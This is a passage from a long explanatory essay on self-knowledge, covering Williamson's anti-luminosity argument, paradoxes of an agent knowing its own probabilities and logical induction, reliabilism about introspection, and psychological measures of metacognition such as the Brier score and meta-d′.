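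Forgetting and weakness of will defeat her intention in different ways. If she forgets, she may never set the alarm, although she would have been happy to run. If her will is weak, she hears the alarm, still thinks that she ought to run, and stays in bed. Both differ from changing her mind for a good reason, such as ice on the road. Her intention on Sunday may feel equally firm whichever of these happens later, so to estimate the chances, she has to consider what happened to her earlier plans.

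Plans to do something repeatedly are more likely to fail. If Ruth resolves to run every day for thirty days and has a 95 per cent chance of managing each run, independently of the others, her chance of completing all thirty is only about 21 per cent. She could be right to expect to run on any given day but wrong to expect to run on all thirty.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Crowds Believe in You*, studied 6,150 "Will I ...?" questions that 1,660 people had asked about themselves on Manifold, a website where users bet play money on future events. The answer was yes for 45.0 per cent of them. Some questions concerned things the person could not settle alone, such as admission to a course, or did not want, such as a relapse, so this figure does not measure how often people carry out their intentions. The final betting prices overstated the frequency of yes by about 4.4 percentage points. Most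 of the bettors were not the person who had asked the question, so this is mainly an error in predicting other people. The paper also reviews earlier research in which people gave too much weight to their current intentions and too little to how similar plans had gone before.

The people who asked about their own behaviour knew something the others didn't. Their bets accounted for 38 per cent of the price's eventual movement towards the right answer, compared with only 9 per cent for people who asked about outside events. Much of this correction came near the end. Some of it may not have been prediction, since a person who bets that she will miss the gym this week can win by not going.

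## How precisely can an agent know its own states and beliefs?

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that people cannot always know even their own present feelings. In his example, a person who is slowly warming up reaches a point at which she still feels cold but cannot know it, however carefully she attends to her feelings.

Logicians have found a similar limit on how precisely an agent can know its own probabilities, meaning how confident it is in various statements. An agent that always knew them exactly would contradict itself. In both cases, the agent can still know a great deal about itself if it accepts a little less precision.

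### The cold morning

Williamson calls a condition luminous if anyone in it is in a position to know that she is in it. This means that she would know it if she did everything she could to find out. Having hands is not luminous, because a blind and paralysed person may have hands and be unable to find out. Being in pain, feeling cold and seeming to see a computer look like better candidates, but Williamson thinks hardly any condition is luminous, apart from trivial ones such as existing.

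Suppose that Clara wakes at six in the morning feeling freezing, warms up very slowly, and feels hot by noon. All morning she does nothing but concentrate on whether she feels cold. She warms so gradually that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next, and there are 21.6 million milliseconds in the six hours. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets out Williamson's argument with four premises:

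- Luminosity: whenever Clara feels cold, she knows that she feels cold. (She is already doing everything she can to find out, so if she is in a position to know, she knows.)
- Margin for error: if she knows at one millisecond that she feels cold, she still feels cold at the next.
- Beginning: she feels cold at six.
- End: she does not feel cold at noon.

Clara feels cold at six, so by the first premise she knows it. By the second premise, she still feels cold a millisecond later. Then she knows that too, so she feels cold a millisecond after that. After 21.6 million steps, she feels cold at noon, which contradicts the last premise.

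The beginning and the end of the story are stipulated, so we must reject either luminosity or the margin for error. Williamson keeps the margin for error, which means that at the last millisecond at which Clara feels cold, she does not know that she feels cold.

One might object that nobody can settle such a question in a millisecond. In *Luminosity Regained*, Berker answers on Williamson's behalf by making the process last much longer than a morning and warming Clara in small steps, so that she has time to decide at each one. The argument also works for other conditions that fade gradually, such as a subsiding pain or a computer screen blurring before someone's eyes.

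### Safe belief

Williamson's margin-for-error premise looks like the premise in the sorites paradox that losing one hair never makes a man bald, which implies that a man who loses his hairs one at a time never goes bald. Some critics think Williamson's premise is plausible only in the way that the one about hair is, and just as unreliable.

Williamson, however, derives it from a requirement that knowledge be safe from error. A person knows something only if it is true in every sufficiently similar case in which she believes it. Srinivasan gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining, but who is looking at a film of rain on a screen that a prankster has put there. She does not know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

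Berker points out that this requirement does not yield the margin for error by itself, because it rules out only false beliefs in similar cases. If Clara stopped believing that she felt cold in the same millisecond that she stopped feeling cold, she would never falsely believe it that morning. We could derive the margin by assuming that if she believes it at one millisecond, she still believes it at the next. But then she would still believe it at noon, which is absurd.

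Srinivasan closes the gap with a weaker assumption, that people are disposed to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who looks at a jar of 1,000 marbles and thinks it holds a lot would be disposed to think the same about a jar of 999. Likewise, at the first millisecond when Clara no longer feels cold, she has some disposition to believe she feels cold, whether or not she actually believes it. So on some very similar possible morning, she feels exactly as she does at that millisecond but falsely believes she feels cold. This makes her true belief a millisecond earlier unsafe, so it was not knowledge.

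Berker objects that if we apply such an assumption repeatedly, we reach a possible person who feels extremely hot but believes that she feels cold. He doubts that anyone could be so wrong about her own feelings. Srinivasan finds this easier to imagine, since prolonged psychological priming, or a philosophical theory, might have made the person distrust her own impressions. This possible person is also very unlike Clara, because many small differences add up to a large one, so her mistake does not threaten what Clara knows on an ordinary morning.

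### If the feeling and the belief cannot come apart

Berker's main objection is that feeling cold and believing one feels cold may be linked by their nature. On the strongest version of this view, anyone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold believes it if and only if it is true. The feeling and the belief might even be the same brain state. In that case Clara could not falsely believe she was cold on any similar morning, and the argument from her dispositions would fail. Many people who think feelings are luminous do so because they accept such a link, so Williamson cannot simply assume there isn't one.

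Williamson answers by appealing to degrees of confidence. Clara's confidence that she feels cold falls gradually. Suppose that at one millisecond it is just high enough to count as belief, and at the next it is just too low. If she does not feel cold at the second moment, she is still almost as confident that she does, and that confidence is misplaced. Williamson concludes that her belief at the first moment was not reliable enough to be knowledge. This is a stricter kind of safety, which requires that a person who knows something not be almost as confident of it in a similar case in which it is false.

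Berker thinks that this is too strict. He invents a unit called the freezon to measure how cold someone feels. Suppose that Clara feels 50 freezons of cold at six and −50 at noon, and that her confidence that she feels cold falls at the same rate, from 100 per cent to 0. She counts as feeling cold when she is above 30 freezons, and as believing it when her confidence is above 80 per cent. These thresholds are crossed at the same moment, so throughout the morning she believes that she feels cold exactly when she does, and Berker asks how anyone could call her unreliable.

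He compares her to a warning light that turns red when a room gets too hot. Any real light changes colour gradually, but we can still rely on it, and we do not call it unreliable for the moment when the room passes the limit.

Srinivasan replies that matching confidence to a quantity in this way does not make someone a good judge. Henry, for example, watches a glass fill with water. When it is a fifth full, he is 20 per cent confident that it is at least half full, although anyone can see that it is not. Henrietta, a much better judge, watches a full glass drain. Her confidence that it is at least half empty stays near zero until it almost is, then rises steeply, reaching the 80 per cent she needs for belief exactly when the glass becomes half empty. But just before then, she is 79 per cent confident of something false. If several of her decisions depended on it, we could expect her to act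 on the falsehood in some of them. Srinivasan takes this as a reason to deny that Henrietta knows, a moment later, that the glass is at least half empty.

In her most persuasive case, Mirra sees a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. The threshold for belief is 70 per cent confidence. Mirra is 70 per cent confident that the first row consists of barns and 69 per cent confident that the second does, so she believes the true claim but not the false one. It would still be odd to say that she knows that the first row consists of barns.

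However, the barns are there whatever Mirra thinks, while the supposed link would make feelings depend partly on what people believe about them. Srinivasan admits that if feeling cold were nothing more than believing that one feels cold, standards of reliability drawn from perception might not apply to it. But she thinks self-knowledge would then be so unlike other knowledge that Williamson's opponents would already have conceded much of his case. She also grants that a creature could exist whose confidence that it felt cold dropped suddenly when the feeling stopped, and that its feeling would be luminous. Her conclusion is about people, whose confidence does not drop like that.

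In Berker's example, Clara never makes a mistake about whether she feels cold. The dispute is about whether her last few correct answers count as knowledge, so little of her self-knowledge depends on who is right.

### Knowing that one knows

According to the KK principle, anyone who knows something knows that she knows it. People seldom ask themselves whether they know things, so a fairer version is that anyone who knows something is in a position to know that she does. In other words, knowing is luminous. Williamson rejects this too, and the example of the freezons helps explain why.

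Suppose Clara feels cold above 30 freezons, and she knows something about her own state exactly when it is true in every case within 2 freezons of her own. She knows that she feels cold only if she would still feel cold at 2 freezons lower, so she must be above 32. She knows that she knows this only if she would still know it at 2 freezons lower, so she must be above 34. At 33 freezons, she knows that she feels cold but does not know that she knows it.

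If she warms at a steady rate, she reaches 33 freezons at about a minute past seven. At about five past, she can no longer know that she is cold, and at twelve past she stops feeling cold. Each further level of "knows that she knows" requires another 2 freezons. At six in the morning, when she is at 50, she can have nine of these levels but not ten.

The general argument does not depend on these numbers. Knowing, like feeling cold, can fade gradually, so Williamson applies a margin for error to it too. If Clara knows that she knows she feels cold, then one millisecond later she still knows she feels cold. If the KK principle also held, her knowledge at six would carry forward one millisecond at a time until noon. But she cannot know at noon that she feels cold, because by then she does not feel cold.

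Jaakko Hintikka, who made KK a principle of his logic of knowledge in 1962, defended it as part of a strong sense of the word "know". We can use the word that way, but if knowledge in this sense also needs a margin for error, Clara lacks it even at six o'clock, when she is freezing and has no doubt that she is. KK better suits the idealised machines of Reinhardt's theorem, because the list of what such a machine knows has no borderline cases.

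Other defenders of KK compare a knower with a measuring instrument. Suppose a kitchen scale is accurate to within 5 grams in normal conditions, and it shows 500 grams for some flour. The display then carries the information that the flour weighs between 495 and 505 grams. In normal conditions, the scale shows 500 only when the display carries that information, so the display also carries the information that it does, and no second margin of error is needed. Perhaps Clara can likewise know from her feeling of cold both that she is cold and that she knows it.

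Williamson's safety requirement suggests a reply. Scales go wrong gradually, and a scale that is only just accurate to within 5 grams is very similar to one that just misses that standard. Both might show 500, so the number alone is not a safe guide to whether the scale is accurate enough. The defence therefore works only if we may ignore similar cases in which conditions are not normal. We usually ignore them when weighing flour, but perhaps not when somebody asks whether the scale is accurate.

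KK may be false even if Williamson's argument about feeling cold fails. *Anti-luminosity* rejects that argument but still gives a counterexample to KK, along with a simple refutation of the claim that people always know whether they feel cold.

It may be easier for an agent to know what it believes than to know what it knows. De Rizzo (2025), in *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, accepts that the margin-for-error argument may show that knowledge is not luminous, but argues that it does not extend straightforwardly to belief. Jenkins (2018), in *Luminosity in the stream of consciousness*, notes that Williamson's argument is about states, whereas the best candidates for luminosity include mental events and processes. For example, a man may know that he has just judged his brother to be lying, even if he cannot tell whether he still believes that his brother is honest.

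### A sentence about its own probability

People's confidence rises and falls gradually, so Williamson's argument should apply to it too. A woman who is 70 per cent confident that it will rain may not know whether she is above or below 69. A machine that stores its probabilities as numbers seems to be better off, because it can look them up. But it would run into trouble with this sentence:

> My probability for this sentence is below 80 per cent.

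Suppose that the machine is always certain of the truth about its own probabilities. If its probability for the sentence is below 80 per cent, say 70, it is certain that the probability is below 80. That is what the sentence states, so its probability for the sentence must be 100 per cent, not 70. If its probability is 80 per cent or more, it is certain that the sentence is false, so its probability must be 0. The machine therefore cannot consistently assign any probability to the sentence.

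In *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022) prove a more general result of this kind. "Typefree" means that the agent may assign probabilities to sentences that mention its own probabilities. Their basic theory consists mostly of the usual rules of probability, plus a rule that anything provable in the theory has probability 1. The theory becomes inconsistent when they add the introspection principle that if the agent gives a sentence probability 1, it also gives probability 1 to the statement that it does so.

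The proof uses a probabilistic liar, a sentence L that is provably equivalent to "the probability of L is not 1":

1. The theory proves "if L has probability 1, then L is false", so the agent is certain of this.
2. Suppose that L has probability 1. By introspection, the agent is certain that it does. With step 1, the agent is certain that L is false.
3. The agent cannot be certain both of L and of its opposite. So L does not have probability 1.
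4. L is equivalent to the conclusion of step 3, so the theory has proved L.
5. Whatever the theory proves has probability 1, so L has probability 1. This contradicts step 3.

The last step applies the rule about proofs to a proof that relied on introspection. This is legitimate only if introspection is an axiom, so that the agent is certain of it. Cieśliński and colleagues note that their proof does not rule out an agent for whom the principle is true without being an axiom. Reinhardt's theorem has a similar gap, since a machine that knows its own code can be right about everything as long as it does not know that it is always right.

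They also show that the agent cannot have an axiom that whenever it is less than certain of a sentence, it is certain that it is less than certain. But it can consistently have the converse of the first principle: if it is certain that it is certain of a sentence, then it is certain of the sentence. They remark that their results fit Williamson's view, which he reached in a different way, that knowledge of one's own states is limited.

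### Giving up exactness

The 80 per cent sentence is much less troublesome for an agent that is slightly unsure of its own probabilities. Suppose that an agent is certain that its probability for the sentence is below 80 per cent when it is 79 or less, and certain that it is not when it is 81 or more. Between these values, its confidence that it is below 80 falls steadily from 100 per cent to 0. We can now look for a probability x that is equal to the agent's confidence that x is below 80 per cent:

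x = (0.81 − x) / 0.02

The solution is about 79.4 per cent. At that value, the agent is 79.4 per cent confident that its probability is below 80 per cent, which is consistent. If its confidence falls from 100 per cent to 0 between 79.9 and 80.1 per cent instead, the solution is 79.94 per cent. As the range of uncertainty shrinks, the solution approaches 80 per cent.

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), showed how small an agent's uncertainty about its own probabilities can be. They proposed a reflection principle under which, if an agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two fractions a and b, the agent is certain that it does. They proved that some assignment of probabilities obeys the usual rules of probability and satisfies this principle for every sentence, including sentences about the agent's own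 probabilities.

Under this principle, the agent's probability for the 80 per cent sentence must be exactly 80 per cent. If it were 70, it would lie between 60 and 80, so the agent would be certain that it was below 80 and would give the sentence a probability of 100 per cent, which is a contradiction. If it were 90, the agent would be certain that it was above 80 and would give the sentence a probability of 0, which is also a contradiction. At exactly 80, no interval that ends at 80 contains it. The agent is certain that its probability lies between 79 and 81, and between 79.999 and 80.001, but it is only 80 per cent confident that it is below 80.

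The agent assigns probability 1 to the probabilistic liar, a sentence which means that its own probability is not 1. The agent is therefore certain, mistakenly, that this probability is not 1. But it is also certain that the probability is above 0.999, above 0.999999, and so on, so its error is smaller than any positive amount it could write down.

Many philosophers have also thought that, on the supposition that one's probability for a sentence is 70 per cent, one should give it exactly 70 per cent. Bas van Fraassen considered this uncontroversial. Cieśliński and colleagues prove, again using the liar paradox, that this principle too is inconsistent with their basic theory. As before, an approximate version still holds, in this case in a theory of how a reasoner can learn about its own beliefs.

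### Logical induction

Christiano and his co-authors proved that suitable probabilities exist, but a bounded agent also needs a way to compute them. The usual rules of probability don't help, because they require an agent to see every logical consequence at once. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfectly rational agent must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that manages without this ability. In each round of computation, the program assigns probabilities to sentences of logic and arithmetic, while a slower process supplies it with proved theorems. The paper treats these probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a probability of 70 per cent corresponds to a price of 70 cents. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader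 whose strategy a computer can work out reasonably quickly can make unlimited profits from its prices over time while risking only a limited amount.

From this one condition they derive an introspection theorem. For each day n, choose a sentence and an interval from a to b. Choose also a margin δ that shrinks towards zero as the days go by. All of these choices must follow patterns that are easy enough to compute. Then there is an error ε, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day:

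- if the reasoner's probability for the sentence is inside the interval by more than δ, its confidence that the probability is in the interval is greater than 1 − ε;
- if the probability is outside the interval by more than δ, its confidence that the probability is in the interval is less than ε.

For example, suppose that on a given day the margin is one percentage point and the error is 2 per cent. If the reasoner's probability for the sentence is 70 per cent, it is more than 98 per cent confident that this probability is between 60 and 80 per cent. If its probability is 85 per cent, it is less than 2 per cent confident that the probability is in that interval. If its probability is 79.5 per cent, the theorem doesn't guarantee either result, because 79.5 is within one percentage point of the interval's upper end.

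The market shows why the theorem should hold. Suppose the reasoner's probability for some sentence was well inside the interval day after day, but shares in the statement that it was inside cost only 50 cents. A trader could keep buying these shares and collect a dollar for each once somebody had worked out the probability. The condition on traders rules out such endless profits, so the price must rise towards a dollar.

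Garrabrant and colleagues also consider, for each day, a sentence that is true if and only if the reasoner's probability for it on that day is below 80 per cent. They treat this probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. If the price were clearly below 80 cents, the share would certainly pay a dollar, so traders would buy it and push the price up. If the price were clearly above 80 cents, the share would certainly pay nothing, so traders would sell. Over time, the price gets so close to 80 cents that no trader can quickly work out which side it will fall on.

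On a given day, the price may be 79.9999 cents, which makes that day's sentence true, or 80.0001, which makes it false. Over a long run of days, the share of true sentences repeatedly returns to about 80 per cent. No quick method of selecting days finds the reasoner's prices consistently too high or too low. The reasoner therefore assigns sensible probabilities to these sentences, even though each probability affects whether its sentence is true.

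### Trusting one's later beliefs

A logical inductor also learns to trust its future beliefs. In the long run, conditional on its one day being more than 95 per cent confident of a sentence, it gives that sentence a probability of at least 95 per cent, even if it now thinks the sentence unlikely. Its present probability also comes to match the average probability it expects to assign later, so it will not give a sentence 40 per cent today while expecting to give it 90 per cent tomorrow.

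By Löb's theorem, a truthful machine that knows its code cannot know in advance that everything it might prove is true. A logical inductor comes close to trusting itself in this way because it uses probabilities and allows exceptions. Take the sentence "my probability for this sentence tomorrow will be below 50 per cent". If the inductor supposes that tomorrow's probability will be exactly 50 per cent, it gives the sentence a probability near zero, because the sentence would then be false, but if it supposes only that tomorrow's probability will be extremely close to 50 per cent, it gives the sentence roughly 50 per cent. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore state their self-trust theorem with a gradual threshold.

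Trusting one's future beliefs makes sense for a reasoner that changes its mind only because it has seen more theorems or thought for longer. Cieśliński and colleagues recall an old objection to doing so in general. A man who expects to take a drug tomorrow that will convince him he can fly should not conclude today that he will be able to fly.

A logical inductor becomes similarly confident that its axioms are consistent, up to a limit on proof length. If it reasons from Peano arithmetic, and those axioms are consistent, it becomes nearly certain that no proof of up to a million symbols derives a contradiction from them. This holds even if the limit grows each day, however quickly, as long as a program can compute the limit. But it never becomes certain that no proof of any length derives a contradiction.

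### What the theorems leave out

These results hold only in the long run. The introspection theorem guarantees that the error eventually shrinks to zero, but the error could exceed 100 per cent for the first million days, during which the theorem would rule out nothing. The theorem also concerns patterns that continue from day to day, so on a particular day the reasoner may not yet have learnt how its probability for a single sentence relates to statements about that probability. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that they have only poor bounds on how long their guarantees take to hold, that their program wastes computing power, and that it does not choose what to think about. They call it theoretically interesting but impractical.

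A logical inductor shows that no paradox prevents a computable reasoner from learning its own probabilities to any precision short of perfection, but it does not show that any actual machine knows them. Finding out whether a particular person or machine states its confidence accurately requires measurement.

### Two margins compared

Clara and the logical inductor each have trouble only near a boundary, and each can know which side it is on when it is far enough away. In the example with a margin of 2 freezons, Clara feels cold without being able to know it for about seven minutes of the morning. At six, she can know whether she is freezing, and the inductor can learn whether its probability is nearer to 70 per cent than to 20.

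The causes are different, though. Williamson's margin arises because people tend to believe the same thing in very similar situations, not because of self-reference. It applies just as well to someone judging whether a glass is half full. Clara's margin would be smaller if she were better at telling her sensations apart. But a machine that can read its own probabilities to the last digit still cannot always be certain of them, because with the 80 per cent sentence, being certain of the probability would change that probability. This difficulty affects only certain sentences, and the paradox does not prevent a machine from knowing, for example, that its probability for rain tomorrow is exactly 70 per cent.

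Gradual change also has opposite effects in the two cases. Because Clara's confidence falls gradually, it is still high just after she has stopped feeling cold, and on Williamson's view this is why she did not know just before that she felt cold. She would have known if her confidence had dropped suddenly when the feeling stopped. With the 80 per cent sentence, by contrast, an agent whose confidence drops suddenly from 100 per cent to 0 at the boundary has no consistent probability to settle on, just as no forecast on its screen can be right about the contrary lamp. Garrabrant and colleagues require traders to respond gradually to prices because otherwise there might be no price at which the market could settle.

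The inductor's margin also shrinks towards zero as it keeps computing, whereas Clara's need not shrink however long she pays attention.

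## What would show that self-knowledge is reliable?

To show that a person's beliefs about herself are reliable, we have to decide which beliefs to check and find something to check them against, which is difficult when they are about her feelings. Even if most of them are true, this may be weak evidence of self-knowledge, because she might have formed them without noticing anything about herself.

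### Reliable over what range?

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman set out process reliabilism in "What Is Justified Belief?", which some philosophers later saw as a turning point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*. On this theory, whether a belief is justified depends on the reliability of the mental process that caused it. A mother who can tell at a glance that her son is upset is justified in believing it if such glances usually give her true beliefs, even if she can't say what she saw in his face. The theory suits self-knowledge, since few people can say how they know that they are hungry.

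Reliabilism faces an objection known as the generality problem. A particular act of forming a belief happens only once, so only types of process have success rates, and each act belongs to many types. Suppose Nina judges one Tuesday afternoon that she is anxious. She is introspecting, introspecting an emotion, introspecting a strong emotion while sitting quietly, and introspecting on a Tuesday. These types may have different success rates, and a reliabilist has to say which of them determines whether her belief is justified. The narrowest type includes only this one judgement, so its success rate is either 0 or 100 per cent.

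Conee and Feldman count a type of belief-forming process as reliable if most of the beliefs it would produce across the many kinds of situation people ordinarily face would be true. They also insist on a principled way of choosing the type, because otherwise a reliabilist could pick whichever type gave the verdict she wanted in each case.

Researchers who only want to measure reliability can avoid most of this problem. A theory of justification needs the right type for each belief, but researchers can measure the success rate of any type, as long as they specify which one. A medical test may be right 98 per cent of the time in adults and 80 per cent of the time in children, and nobody has to decide which figure is its real reliability. But the claim "introspection is reliable" is too vague to test, because it doesn't specify the kind of state or the conditions.

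Goldman later asked for both, and called the task the problem of calibration. He meant calibration in the engineering sense, as with a gauge, not the match between confidence and success. Spener (2015) takes up the task in *Calibrating Introspection* and gives examples of how conditions affect introspection. A person who reflects too hastily may think she is exhausted and low when she is actually very hungry, and drugs can impair her judgement of her own state even when she happens to be right.

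In later work, Spener distinguishes deliberate attention to an experience, passive awareness of it, and recollection of it afterwards. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she concludes that we must judge the reliability of these case by case. Some philosophers think that people have several quite different methods of knowing their own minds. If they are right, introspection has no single level of reliability, just as measuring instruments in general have none.

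### Finding a yardstick

Many beliefs about oneself are easy to check in principle. If a woman thinks she can swim a mile, or that she will get up at six, we can watch what happens. Her belief that she has a faint feeling of dread is much harder to check.

Mckilliam (2025), in *Detecting Introspective Errors in Consciousness Science*, describes two people dipping their toes into the same pool. If one judges the water to be below 20°C and the other judges it clearly above, at least one is wrong. But two people cannot introspect on the same mind. If one says picturing his house is a little like seeing it, and the other says picturing hers is nothing like seeing it, one of them may be mistaken, or their minds may differ.

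Repeating the question many times removes random errors, such as pressing the wrong button, but not consistent differences in how people use words, as when one person reports a "brief glimpse" where another would report "no experience".

Mckilliam identifies two worries about the obvious remedy, which is to compare what people say with their behaviour and their bodies. First, suppose that researchers use a racing heart as a sign of anxiety. They presumably trust this sign because people who said they were anxious tended to have racing hearts, so it is unclear how it could ever correct such reports. Second, if a woman says she is anxious while her heart is beating slowly, it may seem arbitrary to trust her report over her heart rate, or the reverse. Similarly, when two equally trustworthy friends disagree about whether it is raining, the sensible response is to suspend judgement.

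Mckilliam answers both worries with the history of the thermometer. At first, people could trust thermometers only because the readings agreed with how hot or cold things felt, but we now trust them over our sense of touch. The best explanation for the general agreement is that temperature affects both our sensations and the fluid in the tube. Suppose one bucket of water feels much warmer than another, but a thermometer gives the same reading for both. If nobody can find anything wrong with the thermometer, the best explanation is that our sense of touch was wrong.

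He applies the same reasoning to mental images. When people who report having mental images imagine an object, their pupils respond to its brightness much as they would to that of a real object. If these people imagine a pattern and are then shown a different pattern in each eye, what they imagined affects which one they see first. If someone reported vivid images but showed none of these effects, and the experiments were sound, the most likely explanation would be that they were wrong about their own experience. It would be harder to judge whether someone who showed all the effects but denied having images was wrong, because their images might be unconscious.

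This seems a good answer to both worries, but it assumes from the start that most reports are accurate, so it can expose an unusual mistake more easily than one that everybody makes.

### Spener's test: what introspection lets people do

Spener looks for a standard of reliability in people's abilities. We explain how a sighted man finds his way home partly by saying that he sees the corner where he must turn. A lucky hallucination might get him home once, but it would not explain why he can do it every evening. His ability is therefore a reason to think he sees the street correctly.

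She thinks some abilities depend on introspection in a similar way:

- A birdwatcher focuses her binoculars by judging whether things look fuzzy to her.
- A customer in a restaurant chooses between a large and a small pizza by judging how hungry he feels.
- A parent with an hour left for five errands notices that her thoughts are racing, and slows down so that she can plan properly.

Spener proposes that it is rational to treat a person's introspective judgements as knowledge when doing so helps explain what she is able to do in her present situation, whether or not she does it. For example, a birdwatcher who decides to eat a sandwich instead of focusing on a bird is still able to focus on it.

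The proposal provides public evidence about private states, because anyone can see whether the customer left half of his pizza uneaten. Choosing the right size shows that the customer can tell very hungry from slightly hungry, but not that he can rate his hunger on a scale from 1 to 100.

Success can have explanations other than good introspection. A man who always orders the medium pizza and always enjoys it may be relying on past experience rather than on how he feels today. Spener accepts this and claims only that good introspective judgements are sometimes the best explanation.

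Her binoculars example has a more serious problem. The birdwatcher may turn the wheel until the bird looks sharp without forming any belief about her own experience. Some cameras focus themselves without any such belief. In that case, her success would show that her eyes guide her hand, but not that she knows anything about her visual experience. It would help to know whether she can use the same information for something else, such as telling an optician which of two lenses makes the letters blurrier.

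### Why accuracy is not enough

Suppose we have a good independent measure of anxiety and use it to check people's reports at 1,000 random moments. Paul is anxious at 50 of them, but he always says he is not anxious. He is right 950 times out of 1,000, yet he never detects his anxiety.

Nina is also anxious at 50 of the 1,000 moments. She notices her anxiety at 40 of them, but says she is anxious at 95 of the 950 moments when she is calm. She is right 895 times, so she is less accurate than Paul, although she can tell when she is anxious and he cannot.

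We can compare Paul and Nina better by calculating their success rates separately for anxious and calm moments, then averaging the two. Paul scores 0 per cent when anxious and 100 per cent when calm, for an average of 50. Nina scores 80 and 90, for an average of 85. Paul's method is highly reliable over his whole life only because he is calm most of the time.

Even Nina's reports of anxiety are usually wrong. Of the 135 times she says she is anxious, she is right 40 times, or about 30 per cent, because she is calm far more often than she is anxious and so has more chances to report anxiety by mistake. Her reports that she is calm are right almost 99 per cent of the time.

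### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can also say how confident it is. Suppose that Carl and Olga each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. After every answer, Carl says he is 70 per cent sure. Olga says she is 90 per cent sure of 50 answers, and 45 of those are right. She says she is 50 per cent sure of the other 50, and 25 of those are right.

Both are perfectly calibrated, because their stated confidence matches the share of answers they get right. But only Olga discriminates between right and wrong answers, because her confidence gives a good clue to which ones are wrong and Carl's gives none.

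The Brier score, which researchers use to assess probabilities, reflects this difference. For each answer, we take the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. We then average the squares of the gaps, so a lower score is better. Carl scores 0.21 and Olga 0.17. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, explain that the score has three parts:

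Brier score = outcome variance + calibration error − resolution

The outcome variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both, and neither has any calibration error. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different confidence levels are from the overall rate. Carl's resolution is 0. Olga's success rates of 90 and 50 per cent are each 20 points from the overall 70 per cent, so her resolution is 0.2² = 0.04.

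Someone can also discriminate well but be badly calibrated. Fleming and Lau imagine a woman who gets 60 per cent of her answers right and says "90 per cent" whenever she is right and "80 per cent" whenever she is wrong. Her Brier score is about 0.26, which is worse than the 0.24 she would get by always saying "60 per cent". Yet anyone who knew her habit could pick out every wrong answer. We could correct her calibration by translating her numbers, but Carl's answers give us no information about which ones are wrong.

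### Measuring discrimination

To measure discrimination, psychologists sort answers by whether they were right and how confident the person was. For Olga the result is:

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 45 | 25 |
| Wrong | 5 | 25 |

Olga is highly confident of 64 per cent of her right answers and 17 per cent of her wrong ones. We can combine these figures by choosing one right and one wrong answer at random and asking how often she is more confident of the right one, counting a tie as half. The result is 74 per cent for Olga and 50 per cent for Carl, who is equally confident of every answer. Psychologists call this type-2 analysis because it concerns a person's judgements about her own answers, whereas type-1 analysis concerns the answers themselves.

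However, discrimination also depends on how hard the task is. If a person is guessing at random between two options, about half of her answers will be right by luck, and she has no way of knowing which. A low score may therefore result from poor eyesight or a bad memory, even if she judges her own answers well.

The psychologists Maniscalco and Lau allowed for this with signal detection theory, which assumes that every judgement is based on a noisy impression. Suppose a woman looks briefly at a grid of letters and says whether it has more Xs or Os. Because of the noise, similar grids give her impressions of different strengths. The impressions from grids with more Xs form a bell curve, those from grids with more Os form another, and the two overlap. d′ (pronounced "d prime") is the distance between their centres, in standard deviations. The larger d′ is, the better she can tell the two kinds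 of grid apart.

Ideally, her confidence would depend on the same impression as her answer, and she would be surest when the impression was far from the point at which she switches from one answer to the other. The theory predicts how well such an ideal judge with a given d′ could separate her right answers from her wrong ones. Maniscalco and Lau apply this in reverse. They take the separation that a person actually achieves and work out what d′ an ideal judge would need to achieve it. This is her meta-d′. Her efficiency in judging her own answers is then:

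efficiency = meta-d′ / d′

If a person's d′ is 2 and her meta-d′ is 1.4, her efficiency is 0.7. On the usual reading, 30 per cent of the evidence she used to answer is lost when she judges the answer.

Olga's results show why this reading needs care. If each of her questions had two possible answers and she favoured neither, her d′ would be about 1.05 and her meta-d′ about 2.1, an efficiency of about 2. This is probably because some questions were easier than others, rather than because she had twice as much evidence for judging her answers as for choosing them. Perhaps 50 were about European capitals, which she learnt at school, and she guessed the rest. If all the questions had been equally hard, an ideal judge with 70 right answers would have got about 80 per cent of the more confident half right and about 60 per cent of the other half, whereas Olga got 90 and 50 per cent.

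In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) warns that mixing levels of difficulty inflates scores in this way. He compared 17 measures of how well confidence tracks accuracy, using data from experiments on simple visual choices. To test whether the measures worked, he lowered a few confidence ratings for right answers and raised a few for wrong ones. All 17 measures fell. In one dataset, average meta-d′ dropped from 1.14 to 0.98 when he altered 2 per cent of the ratings, and to 0.72 when he altered 6 per cent.

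No measure was best in every way. Meta-d′ rose sharply when the task became easier, but dividing it by d′ removed most of this effect. Subtracting d′ worked less well. Rahnev still recommends the ratio as a default, though he thinks measures based on explicit models of how confidence goes wrong should eventually replace it.

Rahnev's most discouraging result is that the ratio does not reliably distinguish individuals. In data from 70 people tested on six days, the ratio calculated from 400 answers on one day had a correlation of only 0.42 with the ratio on another, while the correlation for average confidence was above 0.86. People's general confidence was much more stable from day to day than their measured ability to judge their own answers. The ratio's low correlation may arise partly because people differ little in this ability, which would make them hard to rank. Rahnev recommends at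 least 400 answers per person for comparing individuals. A single question, such as "How good is your memory, from 1 to 10?", cannot separate overconfidence from poor discrimination.

### Does the report depend on the state?

A person can pass all these tests without looking inward. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots, have therefore asked how a model produces a report about itself as well as how often the report is right. A language model learns from human writing, which includes many descriptions of inner life, so it can produce similar descriptions whether or not they are true of the model.

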